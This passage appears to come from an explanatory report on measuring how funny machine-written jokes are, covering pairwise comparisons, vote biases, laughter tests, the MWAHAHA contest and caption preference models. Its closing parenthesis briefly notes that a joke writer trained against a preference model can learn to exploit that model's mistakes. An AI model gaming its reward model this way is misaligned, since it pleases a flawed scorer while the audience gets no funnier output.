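This is the same model as the version with *e*, but in different units. A lead of 1 in that version equals a lead of about 174 Elo points. For a 40-point lead, −40/400 is −0.1, and ten to that power is about 0.794. The stronger system should therefore win 1/1.794, or about 56 percent, of comparisons. For a 300-point lead, ten to the power −0.75 is about 0.178, so the win rate is 1/1.178, or about 85 percent.

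Small leads therefore mean little unless they rest on many comparisons. It takes roughly 300 independent choices to tell a 56 percent win rate from chance at 95 percent confidence, but only about ten for an 85 percent rate. *HumorGen* (2026), which used a language model as the judge, rates two versions of its joke-writing system at 1140 and 1135. The five-point lead comes from four more wins, with one version winning 449 of its 700 comparisons and the other 445 of 700.

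Only the differences between Elo ratings in the same contest are meaningful, so ratings from separate contests aren't comparable. For example, Tikhonov and Ivanov's system came first in the English part of MWAHAHA, the joke-writing contest at SemEval-2026, with a rating of 1041, but second in the Spanish part with a higher rating of 1091.

The number of possible comparisons grows quickly with the number of jokes. Fifty jokes make 1,225 pairs, whereas scoring them one at a time takes 50 judgments per rater. The Bradley-Terry model needs fewer comparisons because it can rank jokes that nobody has compared directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 percent of the time. *Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning* (2020) describes a related method that also uses the features of each text, so information from similar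 jokes can help rank a joke that has few comparisons.

These shortcuts assume that one number per joke is enough, which can fail when an audience has mixed tastes. Suppose a third of listeners rank three jokes A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The model can only give all three jokes the same rating and predict a 50–50 split for every pair.

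A choice between two jokes also doesn't show whether either is good. Radev, Stent and colleagues (2015), in *Humor in Collective Discourse*, dealt with this by letting raters answer that both New Yorker captions were funny or that neither was. Seven online workers judged each of 15,154 pairs, and most pairs had no clear winner. One caption led by four or more votes in 36.9 percent of pairs, compared with the 12.5 percent expected if all seven workers had picked a caption by tossing a coin. Even the captions that had won the magazine's contest beat their rivals by an average of only 1.78 votes.

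Tikhonov and Ivanov offered the same four answers when they collected 2,543 comparisons of machine-written jokes. They left out the "both good" and "both bad" answers when training their preference models, which learn only from wins and losses. This simplifies the mathematics but discards the only answers that distinguish two good jokes from two bad ones. Still, models built on comparisons have predicted people's choices better than models built on scores.

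### How choices lose intensity

Someone who finds joke A slightly funnier than joke B makes the same choice as someone who finds it much funnier. Suppose 100 people hear both jokes and could accurately rate their enjoyment from 0 to 10.

| Listeners | Enjoyment of A | Enjoyment of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 6 | 5 | A |
| 40 people | 2 | 9 | B |
| Whole audience | 4.4 on average | 6.6 on average | A, by 60 to 40 |

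Joke A wins the vote and gets an Elo lead of about 70 points, but joke B gives the audience more enjoyment in total. A developer who collects only choices would train a model towards A. B has the higher average score, but averaging assumes that one person's 9 means the same as another's, which is doubtful because some raters are stricter than others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out in *Distributional Preference Learning* what a preference model learns from a mixed population like this one. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the model's input, such as who the person is. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such choices ranks outputs by Borda count, a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

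The Borda count agrees with the majority when there are only two jokes, but it may not when there are three. Suppose the 60 people rank A first, B second and a new joke C last, while the 40 rank B first, C second and A last. A beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its count is 0.6. B beats A 40 percent of the time and C every time, so its count is 0.7. B now ranks above A, although the same 60 people still prefer A to B.

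Adding joke C let the 40 people show how little they liked A by ranking it below C. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages each output's position in every person's own ranking, so the number of jokes a person ranks between A and B stands in for how much more they enjoy one than the other. This is a rough substitute, because a joke that someone adores can't rank higher than first. The Borda count also makes the relative average position of two jokes depend on which other jokes are in the dataset.

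Raters can exploit the rule too. If the 60 people who prefer A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's count falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Volunteers scoring jokes have little reason to do this, but people who want to influence a widely used AI system might.

The consequences can be more serious than a poor choice of joke. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users' choices. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their choices removes the information, so poorer students lose something they badly need in order to spare the majority a small annoyance. Still, the researchers don't conclude that intensity should always decide, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

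How much information choices lose about the strength of people's preferences depends partly on how consistently people choose. Suppose the 60 people who slightly prefer A choose it only 60 percent of the time, while the 40 who strongly prefer B choose it 95 percent of the time. A's share falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 38 percent, so the choices now favor B, as average enjoyment does. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, choices rank outputs correctly by average enjoyment if people's enjoyment varies around the average in the same way for every output. Enjoyment of jokes probably doesn't vary this uniformly, because some jokes divide audiences much more than others do.

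Without that condition, no method that uses only choices can always recover the order of average enjoyment, however many choices it has. Scores can, if they measure enjoyment on a common scale. The exact match with the Borda count requires unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs. Researchers who pick the most informative pairs to save money, as Tikhonov and Ivanov did when ranking candidates, can't assume that the match holds for their data.

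As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the model predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested this on a chatbot dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness choices alone, 77 percent when it learned from the harmlessness choices alone, and 53 percent when it learned from both. The method thus detected the conflict without any information that raters had followed two sets of instructions.

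They then ranked answers by the bottom of the predicted range, which penalizes answers that people disagree about. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1 percent of prompts designed to provoke one. The best version of the new method reduced this to 13.4 percent, but its accuracy in predicting the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts was 66.2 percent, down from 68.2 percent. Applied to jokes, the same rule would favor a joke that nobody minds over one that some people love and others dislike.

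### Votes on websites

Upvotes cost researchers almost nothing, since people have already cast millions of them for their own reasons. A joke's score is its total upvotes, sometimes minus downvotes. But a person has to see a joke to vote for it, and a website's ranking system affects who sees it.

In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), researchers randomly upvoted some Reddit posts, downvoted others, and left the rest alone. The upvoted posts were 7.9 percent more likely than the untouched ones to reach a score of at least 1,000, and 24.6 percent more likely to reach 2,000. Since chance decided which posts got the extra vote, quality can't explain the difference. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) attributes the higher scores largely to upvotes moving posts up the page, where more people see them. These experiments covered Reddit posts in general,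 but the site ranks jokes in the same way.

Scores also depend on when a joke is posted. *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (2024) analyzes a Reddit forum for programming jokes, where posts from Tuesday to Thursday scored lower than Monday's. Posts made fairly early in the morning Universal Time, which is the night before on the US west coast, scored highest. Many jokes scored well at first, but similar or identical ones posted later scored poorly. A repeated joke may be less funny to people who remember it, but a model given only the text would receive both a high and a low label for the same words.

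Reposts can also draw attention to something people missed the first time. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) examines YouTube videos shared on Reddit, including 11,297 that users submitted more than once. Many of those that became popular would have gone unnoticed without the reposts. A low score on a single post is therefore weak evidence that people disliked it.

Websites can remove some of these distortions. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares two sites for Oogiri, the Japanese comedy game. Bokete shows vote counts during voting, which can favor early answers and encourage people to follow the crowd. Oogiri-Chaya hides other players' answers until submissions close and hides the counts until voting ends.

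Sakabe and colleagues also provide evidence that votes reflect how funny an answer is. For 200 prompts from the two sites, they took the answers with the most votes, a middling number and the fewest. Four people then scored each answer for funniness from 0 to 4. The answers with the most votes averaged 2.56, the middle ones 1.91 and those with the fewest 1.23. The gaps are probably larger than usual, because the researchers chose prompts whose top answers were especially popular. Still, votes seem good enough to separate the best answers from the worst.

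Finer distinctions need more votes than most answers get. In *Oogiri-Master*, Murakami, Kamigaito and colleagues (2025) criticize an earlier dataset from Bokete because it has only about eight answers per prompt, so voters may be picking the least bad one. Their own dataset has about 96 answers per prompt and comes from Oogiri Sogo, which hides the counts during voting. But each prompt has only about 172 votes, or 1.8 per answer. For part of their analysis, they use the three answers with the fewest votes, all of which had none, as examples of unfunny answers.

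If all 96 answers were equally funny and 172 votes were spread among them at random, about 16 would get none and the luckiest would typically get about six. The top answer actually averaged 10.3 votes, which is good evidence that voters preferred it. A lack of votes is much weaker evidence, because people may have read the answer and disliked it, preferred several others, or stopped reading before they reached it.

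### Laughter in the room

People can laugh longer or louder at a joke they enjoy more, without having to score it. Toplyn, a comedy writer, developed the program Witscript. In a test published in 2025, he and Amir measured laughter to compare the program with a professional who had long written for a late-night American television show.

Toplyn picked eight news headlines that seemed suitable for jokes and edited each into a one-sentence topic. The professional and Witscript, which Toplyn operated, had three days to write jokes on all eight. The professional then submitted their best joke for each topic, and Toplyn chose Witscript's. A stand-up comedian performed the jokes at the same Los Angeles venue on two nights a month apart, to audiences of 35 and 15. The first night included all eight topics, four with Witscript's punchline and four with the professional's. On the second night, each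 topic got the other punchline. The comedian didn't know who had written which joke and told the audience that a friend had written some of them.

The researchers marked the laughter after each joke on the recording, converted the sound to decibels, and calculated the area under the curve of loudness over time. A long, loud laugh gets a higher total than a short or quiet one. On the first night, Witscript's jokes averaged 106 decibel-seconds and the professional's averaged 104. Witscript also got the biggest laugh of the night, at 241. On the second night, Witscript averaged 66 and the professional averaged 99. None of the differences was statistically significant.

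That result doesn't show that the two were equally funny. With four jokes on each side, the test used within each night could reach the usual 5 percent threshold only if every joke by one writer got more laughter than every joke by the other. Toplyn and Amir acknowledged that the lack of a significant difference meant little with so few jokes. They relied instead on a much lower standard: whether any of Witscript's jokes did better than any of the professional's. Some did, but a clearly weaker writer would often meet that standard too, since even good professionals write some jokes that get little laughter.

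The laughter measure depends more on how long people laugh than on how loudly. The median loudness was about 48 decibels on both nights, and doubling the strength of the sound wave adds only about 6 decibels. Doubling a laugh's strength therefore raises its total by about an eighth, while doubling its length doubles the total. The comedian partly controlled the length, because he often started the next joke when he felt the laughter fading. He had no way to favor either writer, but his timing adds random error to measurements of laughs that lasted only about two seconds on average.

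Laughter is also contagious, so the 35 audience members didn't react independently. The researchers argue that this amplified the laughter at every joke equally, but one person with a loud laugh could help some jokes more than others. The audience was reacting to the comedian's voice, face and timing as well as the words, and each punchline was told only once in the two recordings analyzed. If a joke did badly, we can't tell from the recording whether the writing or that telling was at fault. Separating the two would take several comedians telling each joke, in different orders, to many audiences.

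The result also depends on an experienced comedy writer, who chose which of Witscript's jokes to submit. The professional's jokes went through a similar selection, so the comparison was reasonably fair, but it doesn't show how funny Witscript's unselected output would be.

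## Comparing machine jokes with human ones and with each other

Whether a program seems as funny as a person depends on which jokes are compared. *Can AI Make Us Laugh?* (Toplyn and Amir, 2025) describes a laughter test in which each side submitted its best joke on every topic. Other researchers compare typical jokes from each side, or compare popular human jokes with unselected jokes from a model.

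### ChatGPT against laypeople and The Onion

In *How funny is ChatGPT?*, Gorenz and Schwarz (2024) compared typical jokes in two experiments. They ran both in the autumn of 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

In the first, 105 online workers in the United States each answered nine prompts. Three asked for a funny expansion of an acronym, such as "C.O.W.", three had a blank to fill, such as a little-known room in the White House, and three asked for an honest and humorous description of something bad, such as a friend's singing. ChatGPT wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Another 200 workers then scored random samples of both sets on a scale of 0 to 6 without knowing who had written each answer.

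ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the human writers' answers averaged 2.20. Both averages are below 3, the middle of the scale, so raters found neither set very funny. About 70 percent of raters gave ChatGPT the higher average. It did better than 63 percent of the human writers on the blanks, 73 percent on the acronyms and 87 percent on the insults. The human writers were ordinary people paid $2.58 for nine jokes. Outdoing them is a low standard for comedy, but the result is good evidence that ChatGPT could already be funnier than a typical person asked to be funny on demand.

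The second experiment compared ChatGPT with a higher standard, the satirical newspaper The Onion. Gorenz and Schwarz gave ChatGPT 50 Onion headlines and asked for 20 more in the same style. 217 psychology students each scored five of ChatGPT's headlines and five from The Onion. The Onion averaged 2.49 and ChatGPT 2.37. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the two were of comparable quality.

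That conclusion is a little generous to ChatGPT. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of 0.04 points in ChatGPT's favor to 0.28 in The Onion's, so a modest lead for The Onion fits the data as well as a tie does. Also, 48.8 percent of the students preferred The Onion's headlines, while 36.9 percent preferred ChatGPT's. The significance test accounts for variation among students but not among headlines. With only 20 headlines from each source, another selection could easily have widened a gap this small or reversed it.

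The headlines came from The Onion's "Local" section because ChatGPT 3.5 lacked information about the latest news. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the model would have compared with The Onion's political satire.

### The same 25 jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Jentzsch and Kersting (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT, using ten wordings of the request and starting a new conversation each time. Of these, 917 were versions of the same 25 jokes. The most common, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field", appeared 140 times, and the top four made up about half of the total. Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 online in the same wording.

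Many of the remaining jokes were variations on these, and some made no sense. One of the 25 is about a man who puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. In another response, a man puts his money in the blender because he wants to make time fly, but that punchline requires a watch instead of money.

Rating jokes one at a time can't detect this kind of repetition. Suppose a different person scores each of the 1,008 jokes, and they all give a 4. The average is 4, as it would be for 1,008 different jokes of the same quality. More raters wouldn't help, because repetition is a relation between jokes and each score describes only one joke. Pairwise comparisons between two systems have the same weakness, since the scarecrow joke could win every vote it appears in.

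A developer can measure repetition by calculating the chance that two randomly chosen jokes are the same. The five most common jokes in this experiment appeared 140, 122, 121, 119 and 79 times. Squaring each joke's share of the total and adding the results gives

(140² + 122² + 121² + 119² + 79²) / 1,008² ≈ 0.068

Two people who each asked for one joke therefore had about a 7 percent chance of both getting the same one of these five. Someone who asked for ten jokes in separate conversations would have 45 pairs and could expect about three of them to match. A user who asks only once can't see this repetition, which becomes obvious to a researcher with a few dozen outputs.

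Gorenz and Schwarz reply that a generic request for a joke tends to produce stale ones, and that ChatGPT does better with specific prompts and examples. They searched online for its Onion-style headlines and found no copies. But they also asked for 20 answers at a time, so ChatGPT had its earlier answers in context and could avoid repeating them. Their results and those of Jentzsch and Kersting can both be true, because Gorenz and Schwarz tested what ChatGPT could write with some help, while Jentzsch and Kersting tested what it wrote when simply asked for a joke.

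Repetition seems to have continued after ChatGPT 3.5. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model trained with the standard fine-tuning method. Four are about a chicken at a séance, and three are about scientists who don't trust atoms because they "make up everything", a joke that was also among ChatGPT's top four. An alternative training method produced more variety, including a riddle whose punchline is that squirrels make it unsafe to leave clothes under trees. These answers would score higher on a measure of variety, but few audiences would consider that riddle an improvement.

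In *Persona Generators* (2026), most of the standard prompting methods produced jokes that clustered around a few subjects, including skeletons, atoms and a snail at a car dealership. The jokes varied more when the model was asked to write in the voices of many different characters. Neither paper repeats the thousand-joke count on a leading current model, so they don't show how often such models repeat jokes.

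Researchers call this concentration on a few outputs mode collapse, and it affects other kinds of writing too. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) covers 1.1 million poems by 16 models. As a set, the poems lean heavily on the same words, opening phrases and rhymes, though they can look varied to someone who reads only a few. The rarer outputs included many unusual poems, so the models could write differently but seldom did. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces recurring elements in machine-written fiction, such as a lighthouse keeper named Elias, to the training data.

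### Curated jokes and unfiltered ones

When a model repeats a joke from its training data, a high rating mostly reflects the skill of whoever wrote the joke and the judgment of the people who passed it on. Gorenz and Schwarz also guarded against copying by their human writers, excluding 18 who admitted to it. Searching for a joke's exact wording can catch a copy, but it will miss one in which the model has replaced a few words.

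Selection can also favor the human jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov point out that researchers often compare unfiltered machine jokes with polished human jokes that comedians or online voters have already selected. Suppose a person and a program write equally well, and the funniness of their jokes follows the same bell curve. If the person publishes only the best of every 20 jokes, the published ones will average about 1.9 standard deviations above the program's mean. With the best of every 100, the gap grows to about 2.5. A reader who compares the published jokes with the program's unfiltered ones would conclude that the person is a far better writer, even though the entire gap comes from selection.

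*AI Humor Generation* (2025) describes a test with a demanding human baseline of this kind. For each image from popular Instagram humor accounts, university students scored the five most upvoted human captions, five captions from GPT-4o and five from a specialized system called HumorSkills. This is a reasonable way to check whether a program can compete with the captions people enjoy most, but a program that lost could still be funnier than the typical Instagram user, whose captions the students never saw.

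Comparing averages can produce a different winner than comparing the best work. AlphaGalileo's press release *AI generates memes funnier on average, but humans are funniest* describes a 2025 experiment in which AI-made memes had the higher average but people made the funniest ones. This can happen when human work varies more. Suppose a program's memes average 2.6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and people's average 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The best of 100 memes from each would score about 3.9 for the program and 4.5 for the people.

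Whether to compare average jokes or the best ones depends on the use. A chatbot that answers each user once, with no editor, should be judged on its average joke, but a comedy writer who asks for 100 ideas and keeps one cares about the best. Comparing the best jokes is fair only if each source produced the same number, because the funniest of 500 memes will usually beat the funniest of 50 even if the same person made them all.

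### Does it matter who raters think wrote the joke?

Gorenz and Schwarz hid the source of each joke in case raters were prejudiced against machines. They cite an earlier experiment in which people found the same written jokes funnier when told they were by the comedian Chris Rock, so an author's name can change a rating. The evidence on the effect of AI labels is mixed.

Bower and Steyvers (2021), in *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, used 60 jokes from Reddit and 20 by GPT-2, an early language model. They told participants that they were testing a joke engine called JOSH, which didn't exist. In the first experiment, 43 people scored each joke and guessed whether a person or JOSH had written it. The Reddit jokes averaged 3.16 when people felt sure that a human had written them and 1.28 when they felt sure that JOSH had. The gap may reflect prejudice against machines, or people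 may have attributed jokes they already disliked to JOSH.

The second experiment separated the two explanations by assigning the labels. Another 83 people scored the same jokes, but each Reddit joke was labeled "human" for some of them and "AI" for the others. The Reddit jokes averaged 2.83 with the human label and 2.77 with the AI label, a difference small enough to be chance. About 82 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed the deception. However, GPT-2's own jokes, which averaged 1.42, were mixed in and correctly labeled "AI", so the Reddit jokes with that label may have benefited from the contrast.

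Joshi (2025) reports a different result in *Evaluating Human Perception and Bias in AI-Generated Humor*, where 174 participants rated AI jokes higher when they didn't know the source. In *A funny companion* (2025), by contrast, humorous texts scored 1.94 points above non-humorous ones when readers thought they came from an AI and 1.63 points above when readers thought they came from a person, though that difference wasn't significant either.

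The effect of an AI label is probably small in many settings and may depend on what people expect of machines at the time. Hiding the source takes almost no effort, so researchers who want to compare the writing should do it, though raters can still guess. In Bower and Steyvers's first experiment, raters guessed correctly about 70 percent of the time, although GPT-2's jokes were easier to spot than a newer model's would be. A company that wants to know how customers will react to an openly artificial comedian should leave the label on.

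### The MWAHAHA contest

The organizers of MWAHAHA (Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate) tried to design the task to deal with memorization. Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* as the first shared task on general-purpose humor generation. (SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in language technology.) It drew 309 registered users, and 37 teams entered systems in the final evaluation. The systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, or captions for animated GIFs.

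According to the page for SemEval's *MWAHAHA* contest (2025), each text joke had to either contain two words that rarely appear together or relate to a given news headline. These rules make it harder to reuse memorized jokes, since one about a scarecrow is little use for a headline about interest rates, but a system can still fit new nouns into an old joke's structure. The organizers supplied no labeled examples of good and bad jokes.

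*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the final test, 275 of the 300 prompts in each language consisted of a headline alone. Another 24 combined a headline with a word pair, and one had only a word pair. The contest therefore tested topical jokes much more than unusual combinations of words.

Voters saw two systems' jokes for the same prompt and chose the funnier one. Anyone on the internet could vote, except that *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission* (Chiruzzo, 2026) barred contestants from voting in the final round. Voting was due to run from February 3 to February 21, 2026. According to MWAHAHA's *Results* page, the organizers also hired raters through Prolific. They turned the votes into ratings with a Bradley-Terry model and estimated each rating's uncertainty by bootstrapping, or recalculating the ratings many times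 from random resamples of the votes.

A system shared first place if no other system was significantly better. The organizers' baseline used simple prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models at the time. It tied for first in every part of the contest, including the GIF captions. The table gives the results for text jokes.

| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
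| Systems ranked | 33 | 16 | 21 |
| Systems sharing first place | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Baseline's rating | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| Best rating by a competitor | 1080 | 1182 | 1120 |

Voters judged one headline at a time, so their votes didn't measure repetition across headlines. A system that used the same joke structure 300 times might never lose a vote for the repetition. The contest also compared machines only with one another, so winning doesn't show that a system's jokes were as funny as a person's.

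### Little improvement or too few votes?

Castro and colleagues conclude that it will take more work to outperform simply using a strong model. Results from RAGthoven, the system built by Šuppa's team, support this. It used one prompt to plan a joke, another to write 12 candidates, a third to criticize them and a fourth to choose. It also looked up examples in a collection of 98 jokes. Its rating was 36 points below the baseline's in English, 8 below in Chinese and 42 above in Spanish.

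Šuppa and colleagues also built two versions in which the model could call these steps as tools, for up to 24 or 36 rounds per joke. They tried both with four leading models and judged the jokes no better than those from the fixed sequence. The team did its own judging and used only 12 English prompts, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

Alternatively, some elaborate systems may have been better, but there were too few votes to show it. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system, which generated many candidates and picked one with a model of audience preferences, had an English rating of 1041, with a 95 percent interval from 1009 to 1064. That interval is 55 points wide, while the nine tied ratings spanned only 47 points. Two intervals of that width stop overlapping when the ratings are about 55 points apart, a gap at which the higher-rated system would win about 58 percent of votes against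 the other. A system that would beat the baseline 55 percent of the time would therefore usually have counted as tied with it. Establishing a 52 percent win rate takes about 2,400 direct votes between two systems.

The votes were good enough to rule out large improvements over the baseline. They separated the leading group in English from the other 24 systems, so a system much funnier than the baseline should have stood out. No competitor in English had a higher rating than the baseline. If the baseline's interval was about as wide as Tikhonov and Ivanov's, its 40-point lead over their system has a margin of error of about 39. These voters probably didn't find that system's jokes funnier than the baseline's, even though the two officially tied.

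The Spanish result is less clear. The same calculation, using the wider interval that Tikhonov and Ivanov report for their Spanish entry, puts a margin of error of about 48 points on RAGthoven's 42-point lead. The true difference could be anything from a slight deficit to a 90-point lead, which would win about 63 percent of votes. A developer deciding whether to build such a system would want to know which is closer to the truth, but "tied for first" covers both.

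Even a clear result can fail to repeat. The organizers' *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) reports a trial round in late 2025 in which an English entry from insa_abbas was rated 1282 (interval 1228 to 1356) and the baseline 1096 (1054 to 1154). An entry with that lead should win about three-quarters of votes against the baseline. In the final, Insa Abbas's team was rated 1080 and the baseline 1081. *SLPGFJWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Abbas and Abdul Rauf, 2026) describes a system that adjusts a small part of an existing model, using jokes that people had selected and jokes from other language models.

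Several things could explain the change. The organizers counted only each participant's highest-rated trial submission, which favors entries that scored well by chance. The voters were different, and the team may have changed its system. Bootstrapping resamples the votes cast, so the intervals account for chance in those votes but not for a new audience or a revised system.

The contest also can't show which part of a system helped. RAGthoven's final entry used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the baseline used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the comparison mixes the effect of the four-step process with the difference between the models. If Claude with a simple prompt would have done worse than Gemini, the process may have helped and still produced a tie. Testing this would require running the same model on the same headlines with and without the extra steps, then collecting enough votes comparing the two versions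 to detect a small difference. On the present evidence, elaborate prompting didn't make jokes dramatically funnier, but we don't know whether it made them slightly funnier.

HAHA, a Spanish-language contest run by several of the same organizers, used similar pairwise voting for jokes about headlines later in 2026. IberLEF (2026), the evaluation campaign that hosted it, closed submissions on June 3 and published the joke-writing results on June 10, which left about a week for voting. In a separate task, programs had to tell whether a person or a language model had written a joke about a headline. That task included jokes from both people and machines on the same kind of prompt, which MWAHAHA lacked. Putting both into the same vote would show how the best systems compare with human writers.

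## Models trained to predict an audience's taste

A developer who wants to pick the best of 50 jokes for each of 300 headlines can't ask people to judge all 15,000. A preference model learns from an audience's past choices and predicts which jokes that audience would choose.

### Learning from pairs

The standard design is a reward model, which scores each joke separately and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference between two scores into a probability. For each pair that people have compared, training tries to reduce a quantity called the loss:

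L = −log P(preferred joke over the other)

If the model scores the preferred joke 1.2 and the other 0.4, the lead of 0.8 means a 69 percent predicted probability that the first is preferred, and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 31 percent and the loss 1.17. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore change it more than pairs it already gets right.

Another design shows the model both jokes and trains it to answer "A" or "B". The model can compare them directly, but it doesn't give each joke a score, so a developer who wants the best of 50 jokes has to run many comparisons and combine the results.

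Researchers measure accuracy on pairs kept out of training. With cartoon captions, they have to keep out whole cartoons, because a winning caption can appear in several pairs and a model could get some of them right by memorizing the caption.

### Guessing the crowd and guessing the editors

Hessel and colleagues turned The New Yorker's caption contest into a test of this kind. They paired each finalist with another caption for the same cartoon and asked which had done better. Some finalists were the editors' choices and others were crowd favorites. The researchers first discarded captions that were easy to recognize as poor from the text alone, which made the test harder.

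The table shows how often people and models picked the finalist. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The people saw the cartoons, while the two GPT models read human-written descriptions of them. The researchers trained T5, an older language model, on captions alone.

| | Crowd's favorites | Editors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 83.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4, given five examples | 73.3% | 68.2% |
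| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| T5, fine-tuned on captions alone | 59.4% | 64.5% |

The three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, were much better at guessing the crowd's taste than the editors'. Fine-tuned GPT-3 appears to have beaten them on the editors' choices, but the human figures come from only about 300 judgments across both columns, so a gap of five points could be due to chance.

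T5's result on the editors' choices is more surprising because the model did as well as the people without any information about what was in the cartoon. The editors' finalists must differ from other captions in wording or subject, and a model can learn those differences without understanding the joke. High accuracy on preference pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model understands humor, though it may be enough for a developer who only wants to predict the editors' choices.

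Zhang and colleagues trained models to write captions using their larger collection of more than 250 million caption ratings. They tried reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model, and direct preference optimization (DPO), and concluded that both had clear limitations on this task. Captions by GPT-4 and Claude, two of the strongest models at the time, were also less funny than those of the top human contestants. The ratings proved more useful for training a model to choose between captions than for training one to write them.

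### From 67 to 84.7 percent

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 379 of these contests, 279 for training and 100 for testing. Each pair in the main test had one caption from the crowd's top ten and one from places 1,000 to 1,009. Leading models had been getting about 67 percent of these pairs right, and newer models were no better. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 67.0 percent.

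The researchers examined three possible causes: the model might misunderstand the cartoon, miss the joke, or understand both but have different tastes from the crowd. They used GPT-4o, which read a description of each cartoon. They found mistakes in 89 of the 379 existing machine-written descriptions, including one that described two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal, as a turtle facing a snake. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70 to 73 percent.

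They then had another model, o1-preview, explain why each caption was funny. A humor expert judged that more than 85 percent of its explanations captured the joke. Adding the explanations helped a little at most. Accuracy rose from 73 to 76 percent in one experiment, but on the full test set GPT-4o scored only 71.3 percent even with the explanations and five examples of the crowd's choices.

Fine-tuning on the crowd's choices made a much larger difference. Zhou and colleagues formed 20 caption pairs from each training cartoon, 5,580 in total, and trained GPT-4o to pick the caption the crowd had ranked higher. Accuracy rose to 79.4 percent without the explanations and 84.7 percent with them. The explanations seem to have become more useful once the model had learned which kinds of joke this crowd liked. These pairs are a tiny sample of the available ratings, so a developer may need far fewer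 than 250 million to learn one audience's taste.

The paper describes this as expert-level performance, which is plausible but uncertain. Five well-known people connected to the contest, including cartoonists and editors, judged pairs from 50 of the test cartoons. Their majority vote matched the crowd's preference 84.0 percent of the time. With 50 pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, so the experts as a group could be clearly better or clearly worse than the model. Bob Mankoff, who created the contest and co-wrote the paper, had the best individual score, 85.3 percent.

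The experts also had a different task, which was to pick the funniest caption, and their instructions didn't mention the crowd. When they disagreed with the crowd, they may have had different tastes rather than failed to predict its choice. The experts agreed with one another on only 77 percent of pairs, so they can't all have had the crowd's taste. Asking them to predict the crowd's choice would have made the comparison fairer.

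Later work has tried to teach models how to reason about a cartoon as well as which caption to choose. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) first trained models on discussions and guides by experienced caption writers. They then had the models imitate step-by-step analyses of what is odd in a cartoon and how a caption makes sense of it. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward choices that matched the crowd's, with a bonus for well-grounded reasoning only when the choice was right. Their largest model reached 76.1 percent on a version of Hessel and colleagues' test. This score isn't directly comparable with that of Zhou and colleagues' model, because the two models were tested on different pairs.

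### How the choice of pairs sets the difficulty

Researchers can make a preference test easier or harder by changing which jokes they pair. Zhou and colleagues also tested captions ranked 30 to 39 against captions ranked 300 to 309. These captions are closer in popularity, and both are usually competent.

| | Top 10 against 1,000–1,009 | 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, prompted | 67.0% | 55.9% |
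| GPT-4o, prompted | 71.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84.0% | 66.0% |

Everyone, including the experts, did much worse on the closer pairs. Part of the reason is that people disagree more about captions of similar quality, which lowers the noise ceiling.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that their model could serve as a reliable verifier for humor generation, picking the best of many machine-written captions. The figure of 84.7 percent is a poor guide to how well that would work. Fifty captions written by the same strong model probably resemble one another in quality more than a contest winner resembles the thousandth-placed entry, so 63 percent may be closer to the truth. Even that is optimistic if machine-written captions differ in style from the human ones the model learned from. (Training a caption writer to please such a model brings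 further problems, because the writer can learn to exploit its mistakes.)

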